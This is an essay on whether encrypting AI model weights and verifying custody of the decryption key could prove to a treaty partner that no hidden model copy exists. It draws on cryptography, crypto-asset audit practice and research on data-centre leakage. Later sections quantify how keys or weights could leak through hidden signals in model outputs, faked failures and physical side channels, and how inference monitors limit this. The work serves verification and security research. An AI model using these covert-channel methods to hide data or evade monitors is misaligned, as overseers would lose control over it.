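# Does Key Custody Only Move the Problem of Hidden Copies from Model Weights to Keys?

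## What is key custody, and what does it have to prove?

Key custody is a proposed way for a state or a company to show a rival that it keeps no secret copy of an AI model. The owner encrypts the model so that only approved chips can run it, and inspectors then check who holds the decryption key rather than account for every copy of the file. The idea comes from research on how countries could verify agreements about AI, a young field that takes some precedents from nuclear arms control. Such agreements need verification because a party may see a strategic benefit in breaking them (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

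If two governments agree to withdraw a model that both consider too dangerous, or to run it only in data centres that both can monitor, each has to satisfy the other that no further copy is stored elsewhere. The party making this claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. In file custody, the prover accounts for every copy of the model itself. Key custody lets encrypted copies of the model go anywhere, but the prover must account for every copy of the key that decrypts them.

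### What there is to hide

A modern AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described weights in a 2024 security proposal as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*). Anyone with the files and suitable chips can run the model.

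The weights of a large model take up roughly a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it called the 2.8-trillion-parameter model the world's largest "open-weight" system, meaning that anyone may download the weights, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a comparison of models on Japanese financial exams. File size also depends on how precisely developers store each parameter. The largest of the six open models in the technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter, while Kimi K3 uses a little over half a byte.

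A copy of this file is as good as the original because it contains the same bits, and making it leaves no mark on the original. Its holder also avoids the expensive work of training the model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) to train, but only a few to run. A copy can also be useful without matching the original bit for bit. The K2-Horizon team published 23 "quantized" builds, which store the weights more coarsely to save space, alongside the full versions. An inspector who searched disks for an exact match to the declared file would miss every quantized version.

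### From a long secret to a short one

Encryption lets the owner keep a very short key secret instead of the very long weights. The owner generates a content key, typically 256 random bits (32 bytes). There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys of that length, so guessing is hopeless. A cipher uses the key to turn the usable weights file (the plaintext) into an unreadable one of about the same size (the ciphertext), and the same key reverses this. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the resulting strategy as leaving the weights copyable but useless without authorised hardware.

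The content key still has to reach the authorised hardware, preferably without passing through anyone's hands on the way. The usual method is wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, sets out a compact version for small devices that run AI models on the spot. It is a design on paper, with no chip built yet, but its key arrangement is a conventional one:

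1. When the maker provisions a chip, it gives the chip a pair of matching keys. The public key $pk$ can only lock things, and anybody may know it. The private key $sk$ unlocks them. It sits in tiny fuses on the chip, where only a walled-off part of the circuit, the secure enclave, can use it. This private key is the device key.
2. The model's developer draws a random content key $k$ and encrypts the weights $W$ once, giving the ciphertext $C = E_k(W)$.
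3. For each approved chip $i$, the developer locks the content key with that chip's public key, giving a small package $B_i = \mathrm{Wrap}(pk_i, k)$. Naskar adds a fingerprint of the approved software's certificate to the package.
4. The device's operating system, which nobody needs to trust, hands the package to the enclave. The enclave opens it with $sk_i$, checks that the software asking for the model is the approved software, and passes $k$ to a decryption circuit on the same chip.
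5. The circuit decrypts the weights piece by piece as the processor fetches them. The key never enters the memory that the chip shares with the rest of the device.

With the two layers, the developer can approve another chip by making one more package instead of encrypting the whole file again. At the smaller of the two device key sizes that Naskar allows, a wrapped key is 256 bytes long, so 10,000 approved chips would add about 2.6 megabytes to a 1.56-terabyte file.

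Data centres often use a key management service, a system that stores keys and releases them under set rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes how an enclave gets a key from such a service. The enclave sends the service a fresh public key and an attestation, a signed statement of what code it is running. The service checks the statement, encrypts the content key with the fresh public key and sends it back. Hardware for the signing step is already on the market. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer.

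In Naskar's scheme, the developer and the manufacturer might each have a copy of a key. The developer generates the content key, so it has that key before any chip does. The manufacturer either generates the device's key pair or "injects" it from outside, in which case the manufacturer has also held the private key. Naskar leaves supply-chain tampering out of the threat model, which is reasonable for a scheme that protects a developer's product from its customers, but a verifier who suspects the developer or the developer's government has to consider it.

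### Chips that alone can decrypt

Key custody has so far received little more than a short entry in the verification literature. Scher and Thiergart list dozens of mechanisms, including one titled "Model weights only decryptable by certain chips". They assume chips that are at least partly hardened, with their own private keys and enclaves. The developer encrypts the weights with the public keys of the chips that will later run the model, so no other chip can decrypt them. In their view, if only chips named in advance can run a model, those chips are much easier to locate, and a monitor who has located them knows where all use of the model takes place. They warn that someone who opens a chip and extracts its private key defeats the scheme, and they think it unlikely to withstand this attack without substantial hardening.

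Key custody helps only if the weights can't be used outside sealed hardware. That condition fails if someone extracts a device key, if the developer wrote down the content key before wrapping it, or if a plaintext copy of the weights remains from before encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly address the last case. If training finishes outside an enclave, the owner's storage then holds an unencrypted model, which they advise destroying once the encrypted version is ready. They also mention that an insecure backup can undo the protection. So key custody can replace file custody only if the weights have never existed in usable form outside sealed hardware, or if the prover can show that every earlier plaintext copy is gone.

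Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody knows how to show the second of these things. Once other states know that a model exists, he writes, it could be infeasible to convince them that its owner has deleted every copy, even if the owner really has. His reasons are that software is easy to copy, that the weights of the top open models total only about 1 TB, and that ordinary training creates many copies. Many chips hold the weights at once, and the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at successive stages. The K2-Horizon release has 68 checkpoints for its largest model alone, which would total some 50 TB if each were as big as the finished model. Barnett thinks even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not be enough proof, because an attacker might still read weights out of the hardware through side channels, which are physical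 traces, such as power use, that depend on the data a chip is handling.

A much smaller deletion problem has the same difficulty. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of how to remove training data from a language model, removes the data from one particular store. The paper states that this does not show whether backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies still hold the data.

Barnett concludes that governments should avoid training catastrophically dangerous models. If somebody trains one anyway, he would at a minimum monitor what the developer runs and keep watching for escaping weights, though he concedes that they may have escaped before the monitoring began. He doesn't prove that verifiable deletion is impossible, but calls it "an unsolved problem". Key custody is attractive partly because it seems to avoid that problem. If every copy is encrypted, destroying one short key disables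 them all, and nobody has to find them.

### Three claims a custodian might make

"I have no hidden copy" can stand for several different assertions, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another. For a file of weights they are these:

1. The declared copy is where I say it is.
2. No other copy exists.
3. No other copy has been used.

Let $D$ be the set of places where the prover declares a copy, and $A$ the set of places where copies actually are. The first claim is that $D \subseteq A$, meaning every declared place contains a copy. An inspector can check this by going to the declared places. The second claim is that $A \subseteq D$, meaning no undeclared place contains a copy. The third claim is that each run of the model, over some period, used a copy at a place in $D$.

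The first claim does not prove the third. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI that runs on local devices, notes that in attestation, a trustworthy measurement of a stored model is a snapshot and does not prove that a later computation used that model. The third claim does not prove the second, because a copy can exist without being used. The second supports the third only if it held for the whole period. A prover who ran a hidden copy in March and destroyed it in April can truthfully say in May that no other copy exists.

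Researchers have made some progress on verifying which model weights are used, without addressing whether other copies exist. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a method for showing that a device now runs a corrected model from which certain data has been removed. After the check, each prediction must refer to a cryptographic commitment to the approved weights, which is like a sealed fingerprint that the owner cannot later change. The paper calls this guarantee "verifiable use" and places physical deletion of the earlier weights out of scope. The guarantee has an obvious limit for a treaty because it covers only predictions that come with a proof, and someone running a hidden copy in a private facility has no reason to provide one.

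*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for computing power. A verifier must first confirm that declared uses of AI chips are what the prover says they are, and then that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. If a verifier could rule out undeclared uses of every chip in a country, the third custody claim would follow, because a hidden model would have no chips to run on. But the paper covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of chips working for several months, which is the scale of training. Barnett says a finished model runs on a few GPUs, so a hidden copy could operate well below the scale that the paper's accounting is meant to cover.

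When the key replaces the file, the three claims become that the declared key is in this device, that no other copy of the key exists, and that no other copy has been used. The set $D$ now lists keys instead of files, but the verifier still has to establish that $A \subseteq D$. Encryption leaves the form of the second claim unchanged but adds to the objects it covers. The prover must now rule out a second copy of the content key, a copy of any device key that can unwrap it, and any leftover plaintext.

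Under key custody, the verifier no longer needs to track copies of the encrypted file, which is a real gain. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* distinguishes an attacker who copies a locked model from one who recovers usable weights, and only the second matters here. The survey also describes models built to work properly only with a secret key in the device. Later work recovered information about the key from the locked model's structure, weights and answers to queries, without reading the key itself. That lock was part of the model and was not standard encryption, so the result does not carry over to a well-made cipher, but it does show that someone can make a second copy of a key without copying the first.

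### The objection and the hope

The security writer Bruce Schneier made the point behind this objection long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Data at Rest vs. Data in Motion*, Schneier (2010) wrote that encryption does not reduce the number of secrets; "it just makes them much smaller." Keys for stored data must last as long as the data does, and guarding them becomes as important as guarding the data was.

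A small secret is easier to keep safe, but its size seems to make it harder to show that no second copy exists. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 49 billion times the size of a 32-byte key, which is 64 hexadecimal characters and can be written on a slip of paper or memorized. Moving a terabyte takes a drive or a long transfer, and a facility can limit how much data leaves it, but a limit tight enough to stop 32 bytes would stop nearly everything else. Key custody also allows the encrypted weights to circulate, so a prover with a hidden key doesn't need a hidden file, because it can use any available copy of the encrypted weights. On this view, the proposal replaces a claim that was already hard to verify with the same claim about something far easier to hide.

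People who favour hardware custody start from a different problem. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argue that AI is hard to govern by default because it is intangible and general-purpose, whereas chips are visible and hard to make. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops their proposal. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks and certifies what the chip does. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secrets inside, including the private key, and could also permanently disable the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and credits "anti-cloning guarantees" in hardware with preventing covert copying of models, though it grants that most hardware does not yet offer full governance of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expresses a similar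 hope for secure weight modules, dedicated devices that would hold a model's weights and could serve as a basis for verifiable commitments between states.

The intuition behind key custody is sound, because a key can be easier to confine than a file of weights. Ordinary work produces many files of weights, as the 68 checkpoints show, but a key is small enough to stay inside one sealed device for as long as it exists. If it does, the verifier has to examine only that device instead of every disk in a country. The objection assumes that somebody had the chance to copy the key, and the hope is that hardware can remove that chance.

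Most of the engineering behind the hope, however, is designed to stop thieves. Naskar's adversary controls the device and wants the developer's property, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic mainly want to let an owner run a model on somebody else's computers without handing it over. Both systems protect the owner of the secret, who under a treaty would be the suspect. The owner trained the model, may have chosen the chips and generated the key, and broke no law in doing so. It could keep a copy without having to break in, perhaps months before the first inspector arrives. Barnett expects that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract weights from secure hardware. Scher and Thiergart raise the same concern about confining weights to the data centre where they were trained, because security there would have to hold against insiders from the country that operates the site.

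A safeguard that works well against thieves can thus do little against the owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account at a cloud company and edits one access rule to gain the right to decrypt the model. The owner already controls that account and can make the same edit. For the most dangerous models, their paper considers keeping the weights from the owner too, starting with the first stage of training. One way is to train on hardened servers and destroy the plaintext weights as soon as the encrypted version exists, but the verifier would still face Barnett's deletion problem. The other is to carry out the entire training inside an enclave, so that no plaintext ever exists outside it. That would avoid the deletion problem, but the paper treats the design of such training as out of scope.

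## Can anyone prove that a secret has no other copy?

Anyone who has a secret can prove it by using it. Cryptographers call a procedure for this a proof of knowledge, and one of the best known is the Schnorr protocol. The private key is a number $w$. The public key is $x = g^w$, where $g$ is a public element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to work back from $x$ to $w$. The proof takes three messages:

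1. The prover picks a fresh random number $r$ and sends $a = g^r$.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$.
3. The prover sends $s = r + cw$, and the verifier checks that $g^s = a\,x^c$.

Someone without $w$ has essentially no chance of passing, except by guessing the challenge beforehand, because anyone who could answer two different challenges $c$ and $c'$ for the same $a$ could compute the key as $w = (s - s')/(c - c')$, modulo the size of the group. The general definition in *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) follows the same idea. It requires an "extractor", a hypothetical procedure that can recover the secret from any prover who convinces the verifier. For Schnorr, the extractor rewinds the prover to just after the first message and issues a second challenge.

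A successful proof of knowledge therefore shows that the prover can access at least one copy of the secret. Custody requires an upper limit on the number of copies, which the proof does not provide.

### Why no questioning can settle it

Suppose a prover declares one copy of a secret $k$, held in a device that the verifier may query. An honest prover has only that copy, while a cheating prover keeps a second copy elsewhere but otherwise behaves identically. The verifier can send any challenges and choose each one based on earlier answers. Both provers answer from the declared copy, using the same kind of device and the same program.

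Every answer depends only on $k$, the challenges so far and whatever random numbers the device draws. The hidden copy plays no part. So the full record of the exchange, including how long each answer took, has the same probability distribution in both cases. Call the two records $T_{\text{honest}}$ and $T_{\text{cheat}}$. For any rule $D$ by which the verifier might decide,

$$\Pr[D(T_{\text{honest}}) = \text{accept}] = \Pr[D(T_{\text{cheat}}) = \text{accept}].$$

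A rule that catches half of all cheats also accuses half of all honest provers. More questions or unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because nothing in the records distinguishes the two. This is as bad for honest provers as for the verifier, since no answer can clear them. Barnett's developer is in this position, having deleted every copy of a model but being unable to convince anyone.

The argument needs three assumptions:

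- The secret is ordinary data, so copying it leaves the original unchanged. Quantum keys would break this assumption.
- The prover has some storage that the verifier cannot see.
- The verifier has no reliable record of the time when the prover could have made the copy. A key ceremony, in which witnesses watch the making of a key, is an attempt to supply one.

It also covers only the prover's answers, not other evidence such as testimony from an informant who saw somebody copy the key or the discovery of a hidden model running on a monitored chip.

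The argument doesn't depend on the length of $k$. If the secret is the 1.56-terabyte file of Kimi K3's weights instead of a 32-byte key, the verifier can ask the prover to run the model on chosen inputs or to return chosen parts of the file, but a prover with a spare copy will answer just as well as one without. To this extent the objection to key custody is mistaken, because questioning the prover couldn't have shown that the weights had no other copy even before they were encrypted. Size can matter only through the argument's assumptions, for example if a verifier could find a hidden terabyte but not a hidden key.

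*A Taxonomy of Access Control* (Schneier, 2022) summarises a classification from research on cryptocurrency wallets, in which a key is in one of four states. It is safe if only the user has access, lost if nobody has, leaked if both the user and an adversary have, and stolen if only the adversary has. A user who answers a fresh challenge shows that the key is neither lost nor stolen, but it could still be either safe or leaked. A treaty verifier has to tell these two apart, which is harder because the second party with access may be the user's own government.

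### What auditors of cryptocurrency accept instead

Auditors of companies that hold cryptocurrency face the same problem. A blockchain, the shared public ledger for a currency such as Bitcoin, lists how many coins are at each address but not who owns them. Anyone who has the private key for an address can spend the coins there. An auditor who finds Bitcoin on a client's balance sheet therefore has to establish both that the client controls the right keys and that the coins don't belong to someone else.

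LedgerLens' *The Simplistic Overview of Proving Ownership of Digital Assets* (2024), a guide from a company that sells audit software, describes two tests of control. In a "send to self" test, the auditor names a small amount, the client sends it from the address in question, and the auditor looks up the payment on the blockchain. In the other test, the client signs a unique message from the auditor with the private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public key. The payment test may be enough for fewer than 25 addresses, while software can check signatures for millions of addresses within minutes.

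Both tests are practical proofs of knowledge and have the same limit. In *Panelists Discuss Limits of Current Audit Protocols As Applied to Blockchain*, a report by the New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA), a speaker compared the problem to a client who claims to own 10,000 bushels of grain. The client takes the auditor to a farm and unlocks the silo to show the grain, but both the key and the grain might belong to his brother.

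Around the end of 2018, Canada's audit regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board, told auditors in *Auditing in the Crypto-Asset Sector* not to treat access to a key as proof of ownership, because a company could share the key's characters with others. It expected auditors to treat misrepresented ownership as a fraud risk in most audits in the sector, and it described testing access as "necessary but not likely sufficient".

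American guidance is similar. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, accepts signed messages and test transfers as evidence of control in the 2020 edition of its practice aid, *Accounting for and auditing of digital assets*. But it warns that auditors may often need more before they can conclude that the client owns the assets. One misuse it names is sharing private keys to help a company misreport its holdings. The PCAOB, which regulates audits of US public companies, makes the same point in *Inspection Observations Related to Public Company Audits Involving Crypto Assets* (2023). Its inspectors had also found auditors who did nothing to establish that the company controlled its crypto assets.

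Auditors instead accept evidence about how the company has handled the key. PCAOB suggests testing the company's controls over generating and maintaining keys, including whether it divides the duties among different people. CPAB wants companies to require several approvals for each transaction and to hold key ceremonies, partly to ensure that nobody could have made an unauthorised copy. *Auditing Crypto-Assets* (2020), a discussion paper from the Canadian accountants' body CPA Canada, lists controls ranging from generating a key securely to protecting it from being "copied, lost, stolen or shared".

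According to PwC's *Crypto custody*, a page from the accounting firm's Swiss branch, controls have to cover the key's whole life, starting with its generation. Otherwise somebody may have compromised the key earlier, and the money could disappear at any time. PwC therefore recommends having an auditor at the key ceremony. In terms of the indistinguishability argument, the auditor is there to supply the missing record of the key's past, instead of trying to learn about copies from the client's answers.

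CPA Canada allows a narrow exception. If a company bought some coins, kept them and made few transactions, an auditor may be able to confirm ownership with the help of bank statements showing the purchases, without testing how well the company's controls worked. The statements show who paid for the coins, which is what the accounts require, but not how many copies of the key exist. A treaty verifier couldn't use the exception, because nobody disputes who owns the model.

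American securities brokers face a requirement closer to a treaty's, because they must keep possession or control of customers' fully paid securities. King & Spalding's *SEC Clarifies Broker-Dealer Custody Rules for Crypto-Assets* says that once someone has copied a key for any reason, the broker can no longer ensure that its control is exclusive. *SEC And FINRA Joint Statement On Custody Of Digital Assets*, a law blog's account of the two regulators' 2019 guidance, says it may be "difficult or impossible" to establish that nobody else has a copy.

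The regulators have since withdrawn that guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Staff Issues Long-Awaited Crypto Asset Securities Guidance for Carrying Broker-Dealers*. Its interim replacement, the *SEC Staff Statement on Broker-Dealer Custody* (2025), calls for written policies and controls that are "reasonably designed" to protect the keys and should ensure that only the broker has access. A broker can show an examiner that it has such controls and follows them, but it still cannot show directly that no copy exists.

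The profession has become more systematic about this without solving it. In January 2026 the AICPA (2026) added a section on controls to its criteria for issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency. The earlier criteria covered the tokens and the assets behind them at a single point in time. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA proposes controls framework for stablecoin issuers*, the draft of the new section covered the management of keys and backups and was meant for judging whether controls worked over a period. The description of the AICPA's June 2026 course *Auditing Digital Assets* (2026) still calls evidence of the assets' existence and of rights to them "one of the more complex challenges" in this work.

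Audit practice shows that people can make useful judgements about a key's history even when they can't prove that it has no copy. But auditors have advantages that a treaty verifier would lack. A company that holds Bitcoin usually wants to prevent spare copies of its key, because anyone with one can take the money. If somebody does, the transfer appears on a public ledger, and CPAB tells auditors to check for losses between the year's end and the date of their report. A government that keeps a spare key to its own model risks no such loss, and it can decrypt the model in a private building without leaving a public trace.

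The party under suspicion also runs the controls. PCAOB lists the risk that managers will override their own company's controls over keys, and a state could override its own with far less fear of the law. An auditor who isn't satisfied can decline to give a clean opinion, and CPA Canada says auditors must consider doing so if the controls are inadequate and other tests can't make up for them. But a government that isn't satisfied about a rival's model may have to choose between accepting the risk and abandoning the agreement.

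### Having a key without being free to use it

A prover can also pass the usual proof of knowledge without being free to use the secret, a gap that Kelkar and colleagues set out to close. Their main example is a voter, Alice, who generates her voting key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor like the enclaves used in key custody. The program inside will sign a ballot only for Bob. Alice can now sell her vote to Mallory, who wants Bob to win, because Mallory can get proof of the restriction from the TEE.

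Alice and her TEE together can still pass an ordinary proof of knowledge, because the definition's extractor has access to the prover's whole system, including parts that Alice can't open. A committee whose members each hold a share of the key and compute signatures jointly would also pass, although no member could use the key alone. Kelkar and colleagues call a key with such restrictions encumbered.

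Their remedy is a proof of complete knowledge. The prover can complete it only with the help of a special piece of hardware, and has to send that hardware information that reveals the secret over a channel where an eavesdropper can listen. The central condition, which they call forced revelation, is

$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}] < \Pr[\text{eavesdropper obtains a valid secret}] + \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

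where the last term becomes negligible as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows. If the proof succeeds, whoever can see what the eavesdropper sees can copy the key and use it for anything.

Kelkar and colleagues built two versions. The first uses a TEE to guard against other TEEs. Its program reveals the key to the user on demand and signs a statement saying so. This version assumes that nobody can practically run one TEE inside another. The second uses a Bitcoin mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted input. The prover must solve a puzzle within a time limit too short for a slower, sealed processor. Solving it almost always requires feeding the chip two answers to different challenges for the same first message, and those two answers reveal the key, as in the Schnorr protocol.

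Sending the key to the verifier would not be enough. If the channel is encrypted, two parties who each hold half the key could jointly compute the encrypted message without either ever seeing the whole key.

A proof of complete knowledge shows that somebody has an unrestricted copy of a secret, whereas custody requires showing that nobody does. A treaty verifier's position is much closer to Mallory's, since both want assurance that the owner of a key can use it only in an agreed way. The voting attack shows that hardware can, in principle, give this assurance. Alice can still switch off her TEE, so Mallory learns only that the vote will either go his way or not be cast. This weakness would be harmless in a treaty, because a verifier who fears secret use of a model loses nothing if the other side turns the machine off.

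Mallory's assurance, however, depends on where the key came from. In the attack, Alice encumbers the key when she generates it. If she had instead generated it on her laptop and then loaded it into the TEE, the TEE would sign the same ballots, but Alice would have an unencumbered copy on the laptop. Mallory therefore needs the TEE's statement about the key's origin and must trust the hardware behind it. Kelkar and colleagues note that researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a widely available TEE, and that someone who breaks a TEE may be able to forge its statements.

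A verifier also cannot learn anything from a prover's failure to demonstrate complete knowledge, because a prover with a hidden free copy can leave it out of the test and fail in the same way as an honest one.

Even a successful proof doesn't show that only one party has the key. Kelkar and colleagues propose using complete knowledge to stop groups from secretly sharing a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain record of ownership often attached to digital art. They say this ensures that "at all times only one entity controls the NFT", but their formal guarantee is only that the eavesdropper, and anyone who can see its output, has the key. That could be several people. The risk that any one of them could take the token discourages sharing, but two offices of the same government wouldn't have that worry about the key to a model.

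### Keys that nobody has

In one situation, outsiders can be confident that nobody has any copy of a private key. Normally a user draws a private key at random, computes the public key from it, and hashes the public key to get an address. Each computation is easy to do and infeasible to reverse. But someone can also write down a valid address, such as one that spells out a long phrase, without starting from a private key.

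The phrase is the evidence that nobody holds a private key for the address. Ordinary Bitcoin addresses use an alphabet of 58 characters, so getting 20 chosen characters by trying random private keys would take about $58^{20}$, or $2 \times 10^{35}$, attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that is roughly six billion years. Private keys that fit the address almost certainly exist, since there are far more possible keys than addresses, but nobody has a realistic way to find one.

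People use such addresses to destroy coins in public. *Consensus Algorithms of Distributed Ledger Technology* (2023), a survey of how blockchains reach agreement, describes "proof of burn", in which participants send coins to an unspendable "eater address" to earn the right to add blocks to the chain. *Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (2025) found that Bitcoin users also burn coins to create new tokens and to store messages or images permanently.

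The same method works for encryption. Anyone can use a fixed public rule to turn a published phrase into a public key, and nobody will know the matching private key. The indistinguishability argument does not apply here because a verifier can repeat the calculation and confirm that the public key came from the phrase. This check does not require anyone to answer a challenge, which no one could do without the private key.

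If the developer encrypts the content key with a public key that has no known private key, no one can decrypt the weights, including the approved chips. This doesn't help with a model that must remain usable.

If two governments agreed to withdraw a model for good, such a key wouldn't prove deletion either, because the developer could still have the content key or the unencrypted weights. Burning works for coins because everyone who follows the ledger sees that they have moved and will reject an attempt to spend them again from the old address, but there is no such ledger for model weights.

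## When does the smaller size of a key matter?

Besides questioning the prover, a verifier may meter the cables out of a building, post guards at its doors and search its disks. All of these could work better against a terabyte of weights than against a 32-byte key, but the difference is very large while a copy is being moved and much smaller once it is stored.

### Moving a copy out

A data centre that serves a model to customers sends out data all day, so its operator can't cut the connection. The operator can set an egress limit, which caps how much data leaves in a given time. If the cap is $R$ and the secret has size $S$, the secret takes at least $S/R$ to get out, even if nothing else is sent. At 10 megabytes per second, one terabyte of weights takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A 32-byte key takes about 3 microseconds.

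Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. It reasoned that slower outbound traffic turns the size of the weights into "a security advantage", because a thief has to use a conspicuous amount of bandwidth and security systems can then block the traffic. It called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems.

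*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force, uses hardware to enforce the cap. It describes protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The weights stay in isolated "weight enclaves", and equipment physically limits how much data can leave, so the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues state that the method depends on models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and they call for other controls where that is untrue. To keep the outputs small, they suggest processing results inside the enclave and, for example, removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

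A key fails this condition, so the draft requires each AI chip to keep keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer cannot read. Under the draft, transfers too large for the cap leave on encrypted physical media. Once weights leave on such a drive, they have crossed the boundary with permission, and only the key protects them. With key custody, the key would always be the weights' only protection.

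### How little can leak

An egress limit does nothing to stop data from leaving hidden inside permitted traffic or by a route that bypasses the cables. Researchers have recently estimated how much a data centre could reduce both kinds of leak.

An attacker can hide stolen data in the text that the model produces. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so someone who controls the server can steer the choices to spell out a secret message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that fixes the random numbers in advance, repeats the computation on a second server and flags tokens that the model would have been unlikely to choose. The check has to tolerate small numerical differences between runs, so an attacker can still hide some information. On a model with 30 billion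 parameters, the check reduced that amount to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry. For a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the paper calculates that stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. But 0.5% of a terabyte is 5 gigabytes, enough for more than 150 million keys a day.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to treaties. It proposes a gateway on every cable out of a data centre. The gateway would overwrite the parts of each data packet that a sender can choose freely, release packets on a fixed schedule and give the verifier a fingerprint of the contents for later checks. The slack in model outputs could still carry about 0.1 bit per token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs producing text at full speed would leak 40 megabits per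 second, enough to remove a terabyte in under three days. More exactly repeatable computation, which some developers already use in production, could shrink this leak. But at 0.1 bit per token, removing a key takes only about 2,600 tokens, or a few pages of text.

Cankaya and colleagues also consider a prover that fakes hardware failures. If an answer breaks off early, the point where it stops can carry up to 13 bits. Such a cluster normally has about 96 failures a day, and at that rate the prover could send roughly one kilobit a day. Twenty fake failures would be enough to send a key. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block even single bits is "likely futile", and they tolerate the remaining leakage because nearly all meaningful results of a computation are far larger than such channels can carry.

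*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, covers leaks that bypass the cables and travel by radio, vibrations in server racks and cooling water, or signals on power lines. It proposes a combination of metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and surprise inspections. After three weeks of research, the author expected this defence to hold covert traffic to a few kilobits per second, with parts costing less than 1% of the price of the cluster. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to leak. The plan leaves out inherently slow channels, such as heat, which makes sense for weights. But a channel carrying one bit a minute would leak a key in less than four and a half hours.

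| Rate of leak | One terabyte of weights | One 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second (the egress limit above) | 28 hours | 3 microseconds |
| 40 megabits per second (hidden in model outputs, worst case) | 2.3 days | 6 microseconds |
| 5 kilobits per second (physical side channels) | 51 years | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 0.26 seconds |
| 1 kilobit per day (fake failures) | 22 million years | 6 hours |

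To make a key take a year to escape, the verifier would have to hold all hidden traffic to about one bit every 34 hours. A formula from information theory, which MIRI uses for its own limits, gives an idea of how hard that is. The most information that a channel can carry per second is

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR}),$$

where $B$ is the width of the frequency band and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Limiting a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. At such low levels, $C$ is almost proportional to SNR, so one key a year would require a signal weaker by a further factor of about 120 million. The verifier would have to achieve this on all the channels together.

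A slow leak also gives defenders time. Rinberg and colleagues point out that people can intervene in a theft that takes weeks, and that a model stolen over years may have lost its value by the time the theft is complete. A key could leak in full before anyone had looked at an alarm.

A long leak also gives the verifier more chances to catch it. Suppose each hidden message carries 13 bits and the verifier has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing it. Sending a terabyte takes about 600 billion messages, so discovery is practically certain. Sending a key takes only 20 messages, so the chance of discovery is 0.002%.

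A key's smaller size matters because many verification proposals rely on deterrence. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a state won't cheat if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. The ideal system makes evasion "either very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential". A key leak can meet neither condition, because it can be unlikely to be detected and still unlock the whole model.

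### Ten bits and a thousand silos

Arms control had to deal with short secrets decades before anyone wanted to confine an AI model. In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). Gustavus Simmons worked on cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory.

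*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the plan to move 100 missiles by truck among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to hit every silo. In each silo, a Soviet sensor would detect whether a missile was there and sign a one-bit answer, which an American facility would pass on to Moscow. The signature would stop the Americans from forging answers, but they also needed to be sure that only the one bit went out. Simmons realised that the signature could carry hidden bits as well. Ten would be enough to identify any silo, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and the Soviets could then have targeted the 100 that held missiles. He named such a hidden path a subliminal channel.

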